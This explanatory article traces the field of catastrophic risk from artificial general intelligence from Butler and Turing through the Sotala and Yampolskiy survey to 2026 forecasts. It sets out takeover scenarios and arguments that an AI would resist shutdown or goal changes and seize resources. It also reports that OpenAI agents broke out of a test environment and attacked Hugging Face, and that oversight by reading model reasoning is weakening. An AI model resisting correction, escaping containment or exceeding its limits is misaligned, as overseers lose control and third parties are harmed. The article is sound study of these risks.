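# Catastrophic Risk from Artificial General Intelligence: How the Research Field Was Framed and What It Covers

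## What the terms mean and how the field began

Catastrophic risk from artificial general intelligence is the possibility that AI systems able to match people in most kinds of intellectual work will kill millions of people or end humanity. Research on the idea began around 2000 with a few philosophers, programmers and futurists, most of them outside university computer science. For the field's first decade, the people who built AI mostly ignored it. In 2023, hundreds of AI experts signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many researchers still object to this framing, often because they think it draws attention away from harm that AI already does.

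*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) is the fullest early survey of the field. Kaj Sotala worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, and Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. The survey appeared online in December 2014 and has more than 300 references. Its definitions are a reasonable place to start, partly because other writers use the same words differently.

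### The terms

Sotala and Yampolskiy define artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as an AI that performs at or above human level in a wide variety of domains, including ones that are new to it. It would understand ordinary language well and have general problem-solving ability. A program that only plays chess, however strongly, is "narrow" AI. They draw a sharp line between narrow and general AI for simplicity, but warn that the real difference may be less clear. They credit the term AGI to Mark Gubrud, who used it in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. They consider it better in one respect than the older phrase "human-level AI", because an AGI need not think anything like a human.

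The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest, including scientific creativity, strategic planning and social skill. A machine could be an AGI without being superintelligent, and much of the argument about AI risk depends on how long it would take to get from one to the other.

Sotala and Yampolskiy define a catastrophic risk as one that could badly harm people's well-being across the world and kill at least ten million of them. Ten million was roughly one in 700 people alive in 2014, and both world wars killed more. They use "existential risk" for one that threatens human extinction, so a risk that could kill billions but not everyone would be catastrophic but not existential.

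The word "existential" came into the field with a wider meaning. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) classifies risks by scope, which can be personal, local or global, and by intensity, which is "endurable" if the people affected can recover and "terminal" if they cannot. Among personal risks, a stolen car is endurable and a fatal crash is terminal. Among local risks, a recession is endurable and a genocide is terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal, and Bostrom defines them as risks whose outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically" curtail its potential.

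Under the second half of Bostrom's definition, a world government that no one could ever overthrow and that kept humanity stagnant for good would be an existential disaster. It need not kill ten million people, so it could fall outside both of Sotala and Yampolskiy's categories. If a war killed a hundred million people and civilisation then rebuilt, Sotala and Yampolskiy would call the war catastrophic, but Bostrom would call it endurable. He writes of the worst disasters of the twentieth century that from the standpoint of humankind as a whole they are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life." His definition even counts a permanent failure to develop advanced technology as an existential disaster, because it would close off what he calls posthumanity, a future in which people have used technology to go far beyond present human limits.

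This makes existential risk partly a value judgement, though it looks like a measurement. Deciding whether humanity has lost its potential requires a view of which futures were worth having, as Bostrom concedes for one class of his scenarios. In *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*, Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods complain that he sets the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high" and so pushes historical violence on a planetary scale into a lesser category. Estimates can also be hard to compare, because two people who both put existential risk from AI at ten per cent may mean different events, one extinction alone and the other extinction or any permanent bad turn.

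### Early warnings, 1863 to 1965

The oldest text that writers on the subject usually cite is *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that the English writer Samuel Butler sent to *The Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863, four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. He signed it "Cellarius". The letter treats machinery as a new kingdom of life, in which usefulness to people plays the part that natural selection plays among animals. Butler argued that machines were improving far faster than animals or plants, so humans were building their own successors. He expected people to become to the machines what the horse and the dog are to people, and to be treated well, since the machines would need humans to build and repair them. He then called for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was already impossible, humanity's servitude had begun. It is hard to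 tell how far he was joking. The idea he passed on was that something could gradually take humanity's place at the top without any malice or accident.

Alan Turing knew Butler's work. His radio talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951) described a machine that would learn from experience. A schoolmaster ignorant of its inner workings would teach it using two keys that stood for pleasure and pain, and it would keep an index of its past choices and their results. Turing thought that once such machines existed, it "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers." They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits on one another. He said we should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*, which grew out of the 1863 letter. Historians disagree about how much of this Turing meant as satire. Either way, he described a takeover that would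 come sooner than in Butler's "course of ages" and would be carried out by machines that learn.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), came closest to the modern worry. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) begins with an IBM program that learned to play checkers by reviewing past games and changing the weight it gave to each feature of a position. After ten to twenty hours of play and instruction, it could beat the person who had programmed it. One of Wiener's two conclusions was about speed. People may understand what a machine is doing only after it has finished, when criticism is useless, so having an off switch does not help if they do not know when to use it. Wiener compared this to ataxia, a condition in which the muscles work but the patient cannot stand because he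 gets no signal of his body's position.

Wiener's other conclusion was that a machine with no wish to rule can still do harm if the goal people write down differs from the goal they have, which is the core of what researchers now call misalignment. Suppose a military trains a learning machine on war games, because nobody can train it on real nuclear wars. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may well find a policy that wins on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart", national survival included. Similarly, a bottle factory set to maximise output may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped. Wiener compared these cases to the sorcerer's apprentice and the monkey's paw, old stories in which magic does exactly what someone asked.

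The idea of runaway self-improvement came from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, set it out in the form that everyone quotes, though Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, finds it in Good's work as early as 1959. It goes in three steps:

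- Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
- Designing machines is one of those activities, so the ultraintelligent machine can design a better one.
- The better machine can do the same again, and an "intelligence explosion" follows that leaves human intelligence far behind.

The conclusion holds only if each improvement is not much harder to find than the one before, and later writers have disagreed about whether that is true. Good's paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, and he remarked that people seldom raised this point outside science fiction.

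Most of the field's basic ideas were in print by 1965, but almost nobody did anything with them for the next thirty-five years. I. J. Good and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky occasionally voiced concern, but neither called for action.

### Institutes and forums, 2000 to 2008

In April 2000 the magazine *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), a long article by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy traced his alarm to a 1998 conversation in a hotel bar with Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expected people to merge with robots. Joy grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology because the products of all three could copy themselves, so a single robot, unlike a bomb, could become many. He thought small groups could use these technologies because they would need only knowledge, not the rare materials and large plants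 that nuclear weapons had required. He expected human-level computing power by about 2030.

Joy also described a slower way disaster could happen, taken from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. Kaczynski had written that people might let machines make more and more decisions simply because the machines decided better, until switching them off "would amount to suicide." Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but saw some merit in the passage. Sotala and Yampolskiy use much the same idea, growing reliance on AGIs, as one of their two lines of argument.

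Joy proposed "relinquishment", meaning that humanity should stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge, as the United States had once given up biological weapons. The article reached a wide audience. In a reply that July, Karin (2000), the director of an American supercomputing partnership, noted the "buzz" around it, the forums at the Aspen Institute and the CNN interview. But the article did not start a research field. AI was one of three dangers it covered, and the only work Joy proposed for researchers was finding ways to verify that others had stopped.

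The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in the same year with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins, began with the opposite aim of speeding AI up. Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer then about twenty, came to believe that a superintelligent machine could be dangerous unless its makers got its goals right beforehand, and the institute turned to what he called "friendly AI". It moved to Silicon Valley in 2005 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. Joy wanted people to stop, but Yudkowsky treated safety as a design problem to be solved first, which gave researchers a problem to work on.

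Bostrom's 2002 paper ranks ways humanity could die out suddenly, and places "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, after deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living. In his example, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The example combines Wiener's genie, which grants wishes literally, with the power of Good's ultraintelligent machine.

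Bostrom thought it misguided to put the chance of existential disaster from all causes below 25%. This was a subjective opinion, not a calculation, and his case for action depends little on it. He argued that the stakes would justify serious attention even if the chance were 1%, and noted that scholars had written more about the habits of the dung fly than about existential risk. Like Good, he wanted superintelligence early, because it could help against other dangers, especially nanotechnology.

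The circle of people working on the subject was still tiny. Bostrom thanks Joy, Gubrud and Brian Atkins, the Singularity Institute's backer, among others. He had presented an earlier version of the paper in April 2001 at a Palo Alto gathering of the Foresight Institute, which the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler had started. Bostrom was in Yale's philosophy department when the paper appeared, and it was peer reviewed, but the journal had started in 1998 as the *Journal of Transhumanism*, named for the movement that hopes to use technology to transcend human limits. In 2005 he became the founding director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The institute was the subject's first home at a major university and lasted until 2024.

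Most of the work went on elsewhere. The corrected reference list of the 2015 survey has eight entries under Yudkowsky's name. Seven of them point to his own website, the Singularity Institute's, or Less Wrong, the web forum he founded. The eighth is his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited for Oxford University Press in 2008. The institute first held its yearly summit in 2006, with Stanford's cooperation and money from the investor Peter Thiel. One San Francisco newspaper described the summit as a coming-out party for transhumanism. In 2011 the institute's offices were four apartments in downtown Berkeley.

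Growing this way had advantages. A handful of donors could fund years of thought on a question that computer science grant committees were unlikely to support, and people argued at length in public, with quick replies from readers. But it also left the field with little academic standing. AI researchers who came across the arguments found them on blogs, often in a private vocabulary and beside talk of uploading minds, with few of the signals that academics use to decide what deserves their time. They were under no obligation to respond, and few did. The same small group also supplied most of the authors, reviewers and money, so agreement within it was weak evidence that the arguments were sound.

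Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter did the most to set this literature apart from killer-robot stories. He wrote that an AI could kill people without hating or loving them, because a person is "made out of atoms which it can use for something else." Butler had imagined machines as kindly masters and Joy had imagined robots as competitors, but Yudkowsky's AI is indifferent and kills people as a side effect of some other project. In *The Basic AI Drives*, published the same year, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro explained why indifference might be enough. As Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise his reasoning, gaining resources and staying in existence help with nearly any goal, so a capable system could seize resources and protect itself even if nobody had built it to. Sceptics could therefore no longer dismiss the worry by pointing out that machines have no malice.

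### Scepticism and acceptance, 2009 to 2015

The AI profession made its first collective assessment of the field's long-term future in 2009, when Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, convened a panel of leading AI scientists. They met at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering in 1975. The panel reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, a coming "singularity" and large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. Its members nevertheless agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex computer systems would be worthwhile, to minimise unexpected outcomes.

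People on both sides quote this result, and it gives each some support. It is good evidence that informed people in 2009 generally considered the catastrophic scenarios unlikely. It is weaker evidence about the scenarios themselves, since the panel was reporting its members' judgement. The research the panel recommended overlaps a good deal with what safety researchers later did, though the panel wanted it for more ordinary reasons.

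Philosophers soon took up the subject. In 2010 David Chalmers, well known for his work on consciousness, published *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. The paper rebuilt Good's argument from explicit premises: there will be human-level AI; if there is, AI above human level will follow before long; and if that happens, there will be AI as far beyond the cleverest human as the cleverest human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers added the proviso that nothing, such as a war or a deliberate decision, gets in the way. Critics now had to say which premise was false, and the journal gave much of a 2012 volume to replies. Chalmers also gave the subject credibility because he was a respected philosopher with no stake in the Berkeley institute.

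Cambridge followed Oxford in 2012, when the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. AI was one of several subjects it covered. Tallinn's role was typical of these years, when individual donors did much to establish new centres at old universities.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, also from Oxford University Press, came out in 2014. It gathered two decades of scattered arguments and emphasized that a system with the wrong goals might behave well until people could no longer stop it, which makes testing hard. By the following year, Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk were all voicing concern in public. Sotala and Yampolskiy had finished the first version of their survey before the book appeared and had no time to work it in, so the survey describes the field just before it became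 famous. Their paper has MIRI's name on its first page and was published in *Physica Scripta*, a physics journal, which suggests that such work still had few obvious outlets in 2014.

The physicist Max Tegmark, Tallinn and others founded the Future of Life Institute in the Boston area in 2014. In January 2015 the institute brought AI researchers and risk theorists together at a conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter calling for research on making AI "robust and beneficial". Musk gave ten million dollars for such research, and that summer the institute divided about seven million of it among 37 projects, many of them at universities. For the first time, a computer scientist could win a grant to work on the problem while keeping an ordinary academic post.

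The letter's wording helps explain why so many AI researchers signed. It praised AI's great potential, spoke of avoiding "pitfalls", and did not mention extinction. The accompanying list of research priorities covered law, employment, verification, security and long-term control, so even a researcher who doubted everything in Bostrom's book could still sign. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, wrote up the list with Daniel Dewey and Tegmark for *AI Magazine*, published by the AAAI, whose panel had been very doubtful six years earlier.

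## The case that AGI could be catastrophic and deserves early research

The open letter of January 2015 asked for research on long-term control but did not argue that AGI could kill people on a vast scale. Sotala and Yampolskiy had made that argument a few weeks earlier in the opening pages of their survey, which is a useful source because it brings together scattered papers and says who claimed what. They describe two routes to disaster. In the first, people hand over work and decisions to AGIs until they can no longer take them back. In the second, AGIs become far more numerous or far more intelligent so quickly that people have no time to respond. Both routes end with AGIs holding great power, so both depend on the further claim that powerful AGIs could do enormous harm without anyone intending it. The survey mentions only briefly that people might deliberately use AGI to build weapons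 or seize power.

### Gradual dependence

The gradual route starts with ordinary economics. Once a machine does a job nearly as well as a person, employers will compare its price with a salary, and the machine may also work faster, for longer and with fewer mistakes. Narrow AI meets only part of this demand, because engineers often have to redesign a narrow system for each new task. As they automate the easier tasks, work that calls for flexibility makes up a growing part of the economy. Each success of narrow AI therefore raises the reward for building an AGI, which could learn one job after another. Sotala and Yampolskiy expect that it will eventually make economic sense to automate nearly all jobs. Governments were also pushing for automation. In 2000 the US Congress told the armed forces to make a third of their deep-strike aircraft unmanned by 2010 and a third of their ground combat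 vehicles by 2015.

An AGI could gain power by running a company as its chief executive, or just by doing the countless small tasks the company needs to keep operating. In the second case, people would still give the orders but would depend on the AGI to get anything done, and each year they would find it harder to replace. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices to which rapid automated trading contributed, as a small example of machines doing damage before a supervisor could react.

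This route assumes less than the other because it involves no breakthrough, and a sensible manager might take each step for a good reason. But dependence alone is not a catastrophe. People depend on the power grid, and hardly anyone thinks it threatens human control. The danger comes when the thing people rely on acts against their interests. The economics gives no reason to expect that, so the reason has to come from the argument about goals.

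### A sudden jump

Writers on the subject call the passage from roughly human ability to far beyond it a takeoff. Sotala and Yampolskiy borrow three scenarios from the AGI researchers Stephan Bugaj and Ben Goertzel:

- **Capped intelligence.** Something stops every AGI from rising above a set level, roughly comparable with humans.
- **Soft takeoff.** AGIs become far more powerful than people, but slowly enough for people to go on dealing with them and correcting them along the way.
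- **Hard takeoff.** An AGI gains power so fast that it takes effective control of the world within a few years or less.

Bugaj and Goertzel had used "hard" only for takeoffs lasting months. Sotala and Yampolskiy extended the term to takeoffs lasting a few years, because society might need longer than that to react. A takeoff that another writer calls soft can therefore count as hard in their survey.

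The speed of takeoff determines which precautions could work. In a soft takeoff, people could solve ethical problems as they came up, without first needing a complete theory of human values. A hard takeoff leaves little room for correcting mistakes, which is why Yudkowsky treats it as the worst case. But a soft takeoff would also give many groups time to build competing AGIs, and the AGIs least constrained by goals such as respecting human values might win.

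The survey gives three mechanisms for a hard takeoff. One is a *hardware overhang*, in which hardware advances faster than software. Bostrom had estimated the brain's computing capacity at around 10^17 operations per second, and the roboticist Hans Moravec at 10^14. In November 2012 the fastest supercomputer reached 10^16, which is a hundred brains by Moravec's estimate and a tenth of one by Bostrom's, though Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that the units do not convert reliably. Nobody had software that could learn as generally as a brain does. If computers kept getting cheaper in the meantime, whoever wrote it might be able to run thousands or millions of copies at once. The change would be gradual if the software developed through a long series of 1% improvements, but abrupt if a single upgrade took it from the level of a chimpanzee to that of a person.

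Progress since then has only partly followed this pattern. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), attributes most of it to growing computing power, with new algorithms discovered along the way. On his account, ability has risen together with computing power, rather than lagging behind it until someone had the right idea. The prediction about copies has held up better, as OpenAI's own use of AI shows.

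In a *speed explosion*, an AGI speeds up its own thinking by designing faster chips. Suppose an AGI that thinks at human pace takes two years to design hardware on which it runs twice as fast. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Any number of doublings would take less than four years in total. Physical limits would eventually end this acceleration, as would any step that still took people or factories a fixed time. Sotala and Yampolskiy accept that a rapid speed explosion requires automating most of chip manufacturing first.

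The *intelligence explosion* is Good's idea of machines designing better machines. Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect it to go faster than any improvement in intelligence before it. Natural selection made people cleverer, and people have improved themselves somewhat through their own efforts, but nobody has been able to change the basic workings of the mind that does the improving. A mind that could edit itself might be able to change them. His argument assumes that there are large improvements for it to find. J. Storrs Hall, an AI writer, doubted that a single AGI would bother to improve itself, since it would gain more by doing what it was good at and trading for the rest, but he thought a community of AGIs trading with one another might improve quickly and leave people behind. The economist Robin Hanson accepted that AGI could make the economy double in months rather than years, but he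 saw this as another Industrial Revolution and doubted that it would be a major danger.

Sotala and Yampolskiy add that a takeoff might be soft for years and then turn hard, and they illustrate this with bottlenecks. Suppose people and machines develop AGI together, and the machines' part takes no time. Development then takes only as long as the work that still needs people. If that is half of the original work, development goes twice as fast as it did before automation, and if it is a hundredth, a hundred times as fast. Cutting the human share from 50% to 1% therefore speeds development up 50 times. The survey gives the figure as "ninety-nine times", which is roughly the speedup when starting from no automation, but the error does not affect the argument. People who had seen automation take over half the work and only double the pace might well feel safe when they were not.

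The assumption that machines take no time matters more than the slip. The calculation uses Amdahl's law, which engineers use to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole computer. If people must still do a share *h* of the work, and machines do the rest *s* times as fast as people would, development speeds up by a factor of 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

| Share of work that still needs people | Machines take no time | Machines are 100 times as fast as people | Machines are 10 times as fast as people |
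|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.98 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 9.2 |

If machines are only ten times as fast as people, cutting the human share of the work from 50% to 1% makes development about five times as fast, which is a big change but not an explosion.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August 2026 the company's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) for every workday of human labour. OpenAI warned that research as a whole would probably speed up less than such numbers suggest, because computing power is limited and the tasks that are hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, and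 high-level planning was still a minimal part of what the agents did. On Sotala and Yampolskiy's reasoning, this is the stage at which people are most likely to underrate what comes next, provided that planning and judgement can be automated like the rest, which nobody has shown.

### Why indifference would be enough

The argument about harm centres on Omohundro's point that resources and survival help with almost any goal, which he and Bostrom drew from standard economics. Omohundro added that others can exploit an agent whose choices break certain axioms of rationality, so an AGI that understood this would alter itself to act more like the rational agent described in textbooks. Such a system might copy itself, break into other computers and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would also try to improve itself, even if its designers had never intended that.

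Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, spell out a step that the survey passes over quickly. People who build something new usually get it wrong at first, notice, and fix it. If an advanced AI were not doing what they meant, they would try to switch it off or change its goals. But the system could not achieve its current goal if it were shut down or given a different one, so it would have a reason to resist both. If it were also far cleverer than the people trying to correct it, it would probably succeed. Engineers could then no longer rely on their usual method of trial and error, which is why people who accept the argument care so much about getting things right beforehand.

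Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that an AI can combine any level of intelligence with any goal, including goals that people would find worthless. It is the standard reply to the hope that a very intelligent machine would see for itself that killing people is wrong. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that an AGI might understand human values perfectly well without sharing them, much as people understand their opponents and still disagree. These arguments are convincing about what is possible, but they don't show which goals a particular way of building AI tends to produce. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told *El País* in 2024 that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, and she could still be right about the goals AI systems tend to have.

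According to the survey, nobody knows how to write down good goals for an AGI. Philosophers have no satisfactory formal account of human values, and the simple theories go wrong when a powerful machine applies them literally. A machine told to satisfy as many preferences as possible might alter people's brains so that they want only what is easy to supply. The economist James Miller compares the problem to drafting laws, which work only because judges apply a great deal of common sense that no legislator could write down.

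Yudkowsky thinks it would not be enough for an AGI to respect most human values, or a small core of them, because value is "fragile". An AGI that had every human value except novelty could fill the solar system with minds that repeat the same delightful experience over and over. This would be a disaster in Bostrom's wide sense, since humanity would have lost its potential, but a reader who mainly wants people to survive could fairly call it a different problem. The argument about brains and preferences is stronger because almost everybody would object to the result.

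Sotala and Yampolskiy also say people often forget that making only some AGIs safe would not be enough. Any solution must make nearly all of them safe or keep the unsafe ones from doing much damage.

### Four reasons one might have for ignoring the danger

The survey's case for early research rests on a challenge to people who would ignore the subject entirely. Sotala and Yampolskiy think such people need to be confident of at least one of these:

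1. AGI is very remote.
2. AGI carries no major risk even if someone creates it.
3. People can do very little effective work on the problem at this stage.
4. It would not matter if AGIs destroyed humanity.

Several distinguished people held that AGI was remote, among them the computer engineers Gordon Bell and Gordon Moore and the cognitive scientists Douglas Hofstadter and Steven Pinker. Selmer Bringsjord called the belief that it would come this century "fideistic", meaning based on faith. Sotala and Yampolskiy argued that nobody could justifiably be very sure that AGI was near, or that it was not, because experts disagreed widely and people who forecast events decades away never get the quick feedback that experts in other fields learn from. Their argument has held up, since AI has advanced much faster than those sceptics expected. Yampolskiy (2021) added in *AI Risk Skepticism* that even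 a distant AGI may need attention now, because safety could take longer to develop than AGI itself.

The survey also compares the risk from AGI with that from asteroids. The astronomer Bill Napier reviewed ways of estimating how often an impact large enough to threaten civilisation occurs. Many models give one every 500,000 years or longer, and some are consistent with one every 100,000. Even at the higher rate, the chance of such an impact in the next hundred years is just under 0.1%, yet most people consider asteroid defence worth studying. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought AGI was considerably more likely than that to arrive within the century, with a reasonable chance that a hard takeoff would follow.

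The comparison with asteroids is not quite fair, because it sets the chance of a disaster beside the chance of a technology. The risk from AGI is the chance that somebody builds it multiplied by the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. Even so, the argument holds up. A reader who thinks AGI is as likely as not this century would have to put the chance that it then causes a catastrophe below one in 500 before the risk fell below that from asteroids. The comparison also leaves out whether research would help. An astronomer who finds a dangerous asteroid early knows roughly what to do, which is to push it off course, but AGI researchers in 2014 had nothing comparable.

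The survey gives most of its space to people who thought AGI would carry little risk, and its replies to them vary in quality.

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, pointed out that there were no good examples of algorithms that could be improved indefinitely. The physicist David Deutsch thought superintelligence impossible, because human minds can already reason about anything and a computer can at best speed up the experiments needed to test ideas. Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey replies to both that AGIs could be dangerous without being much cleverer than people. They could copy themselves, and copies of one design might coordinate better than people do. An AGI that merely thought twice as fast as a person would win any intellectual contest with a time limit. This is a good reply, but if McDermott is right, the intelligence explosion may stall, and a hard takeoff would then have to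 come from more hardware and more copies. However, an explosion wouldn't need indefinite improvement, only enough to put machines far ahead of people. Deutsch also objected that people's ability to cope with change will grow along with the speed of change. The survey reports this objection but doesn't answer it. It is probably the better of his two, and it has since returned as the idea that safe AI will defend people against dangerous AI.

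Francis Heylighen, a cybernetician in Brussels, argued that a society of many minds will always outmatch a single computer, and that superintelligence would come as a "global brain" made of everyone on Earth and their machines. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply in their survey that AGIs could also spread across the internet, and that many copies of one mind might be better thought of as parts of a whole. If enough of them joined, humans could become a minority in the global brain. The reply shows that AGI need not be a lone machine, but it assumes that the copies communicate perfectly, and copies of one mind would presumably share their mistakes. OpenAI's research staff in 2026, with three days of agent work for each day of human work, look more like Heylighen's mixed society than Good's single ultraintelligent machine, though the humans among them also look like the minority Sotala and Yampolskiy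 described.

The remaining objections concern motive. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, thought the dangers of AGI would be no worse than those of other technologies. Blay Whitby, a philosopher of technology, wrote that the most intelligent people have not consistently gained the most authority in history, and that AGIs would have no particular reason to act against people. Sotala and Yampolskiy answer with Omohundro's argument about resources and self-preservation. That answers Whitby on motive, but only for systems that pursue goals over time. The argument barely applies to a program that answers a question and then stops, and in 2014 nobody knew which kind of system AGI would be. AI companies have since worked hard to build agents, so the reply applies more widely now than it did then. In the summer of 2026 some of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked another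 company, Hugging Face.

Whitby's historical comparison is between people, whose abilities are close together on any scale that includes other animals. Stuart Russell uses the wider gap between humans and chimpanzees. Asked how a superintelligent AI might wipe out humanity, he told the news agency AFP, in Gulf News' *AI researchers warn superintelligence could threaten humanity*, that chimpanzees could not list all the ways in which humans might wipe them out. Humans have great power over chimpanzees and bear them no particular ill will. The analogy illustrates the worry but does not show that a similar gap will open between AI and humans.

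The survey argues that useful work was possible in 2014, partly because research might show that whole classes of AGI design are unsafe, which is better to know before companies have invested heavily in them. Of the survey's arguments, this one has held up least well. Pachocki says that progress on aligning AI with human wishes has generally been "very intertwined with general AI progress". For example, he says that training models on people's judgements of their answers was key to the first AI assistants, and that reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works became possible only when models reasoned in words. Neither method was available to a researcher in 2014, so those who said that later work would be better suited to AGI as it developed had a point. Early work did help to build a research community. Paul Christiano, for example, wrote an influential paper on AI safety in 2016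 with Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, a leading AI company.

Very few people have defended the view that human extinction would not matter. The philosopher Eric Dietrich argued that humans do so much harm to each other and to other species that nobody need regret their extinction, as long as machines carried on the good side of humanity. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis thought that on a cosmic scale it would be better for more intelligent beings to replace people. Bostrom replied that such beings might not be conscious, or might care for nothing that people value, such as humour, friendship or music. Sotala and Yampolskiy say that much about people is worth preserving. This is a value judgment that Dietrich could reject, but few readers will.

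Someone who rejects all four propositions has conceded only that the subject deserves some attention. The list leaves out cost, although Sotala and Yampolskiy had allowed a few pages earlier that doing nothing could be reasonable if the remedies were too expensive. The same concern is behind the philosophers Alfred Nordmann and Daniel Dennett's complaint that worrying about AGI uses up attention needed elsewhere. The argument from four propositions is a strong case against ignoring catastrophic risk, but it does not show that the risk should come before other problems.

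### Why the matter came to look urgent

By 2023 far more people accepted that the subject deserved attention. On 30 May that year the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published its *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a one-sentence call to treat the risk as "a global priority" like pandemics and nuclear war. More than a hundred professors of AI signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most-cited computer scientists, and so did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Other signatories included Eric Horvitz, who had convened the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009, and Dennett, who had once called AGI risk an "imprudent pastime".

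The statement gives no reasons, dates or remedies, which let people with quite different views agree to it. The center explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a very short text might help. The statement is therefore good evidence that serious concern had spread well beyond the small circle of 2008, but it does little to support any particular account of how AI could kill everyone.

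Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI gave such an account in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which concludes that everyone will die if companies build superhuman AI with present methods. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* summarises their reasons: nothing stops AI at the human level; the goals that people try to instil in training will stop mattering once a system can rewrite itself; and engineers cannot inspect a neural network to find out what it plans, because developers grow these networks rather than design them.

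This argument differs from the 2014 one in one important way. Sotala and Yampolskiy pictured programmers trying to write human values into a machine and leaving something out. Developers of modern AI systems adjust an enormous network many times until it behaves as they want, rather than writing values into it line by line. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that good behaviour in training is too little evidence of what the system will do later, when it is more capable and the circumstances are new.

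Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, agrees with much of this even though his company is trying to build such systems. He too calls AI "grown more than designed", and he writes that one cannot assume it holds to human principles by default. He sees the central difficulty as generalisation, or how a system will act in situations unlike those it was trained on. He describes two main methods of alignment training, each with a weakness. Developers can reward good behaviour during training, but this is brittle in situations the training did not cover. In the attack on Hugging Face, he says, the agents respected a rule against manipulating people but broke other limits that their training should have taught them. Developers can also steer a model towards the well-behaved parts of the human writing it has learned from, but enough further training on very hard objectives may then teach it to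 bend its decent-sounding reasoning to fit the goal. He adds that OpenAI is gradually losing its ability to check models by reading their reasoning.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should build superhuman AI. Pachocki concludes that companies should slow down when they are not confident of safety, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common, but he also thinks companies need smarter models to defend against the dangers of other AI. Kahn (2026) calls this reasoning circular in an independent report, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. The reasoning is at least uncomfortable, but it is not absurd, because if others will build dangerous AI anyway, having no defence is also dangerous. The certainty in the book's title is harder to defend. The book's arguments support the view that a superhuman AI built today could well have goals its makers did not intend,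 but they do not rule out that training works better than Yudkowsky and Soares expect, or that developers find failures while the systems are still weak enough to correct.

In 2026 the argument changed from whether to start early to whether there was any time left, mainly because of evidence that AI had begun to speed up AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used an estimate by METR, which tests AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had in the past. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had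 given less than a 4% chance of this happening by November 2026. They now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They called for a pause because companies are not on track to align such a system, and a misaligned one would then design its successors.

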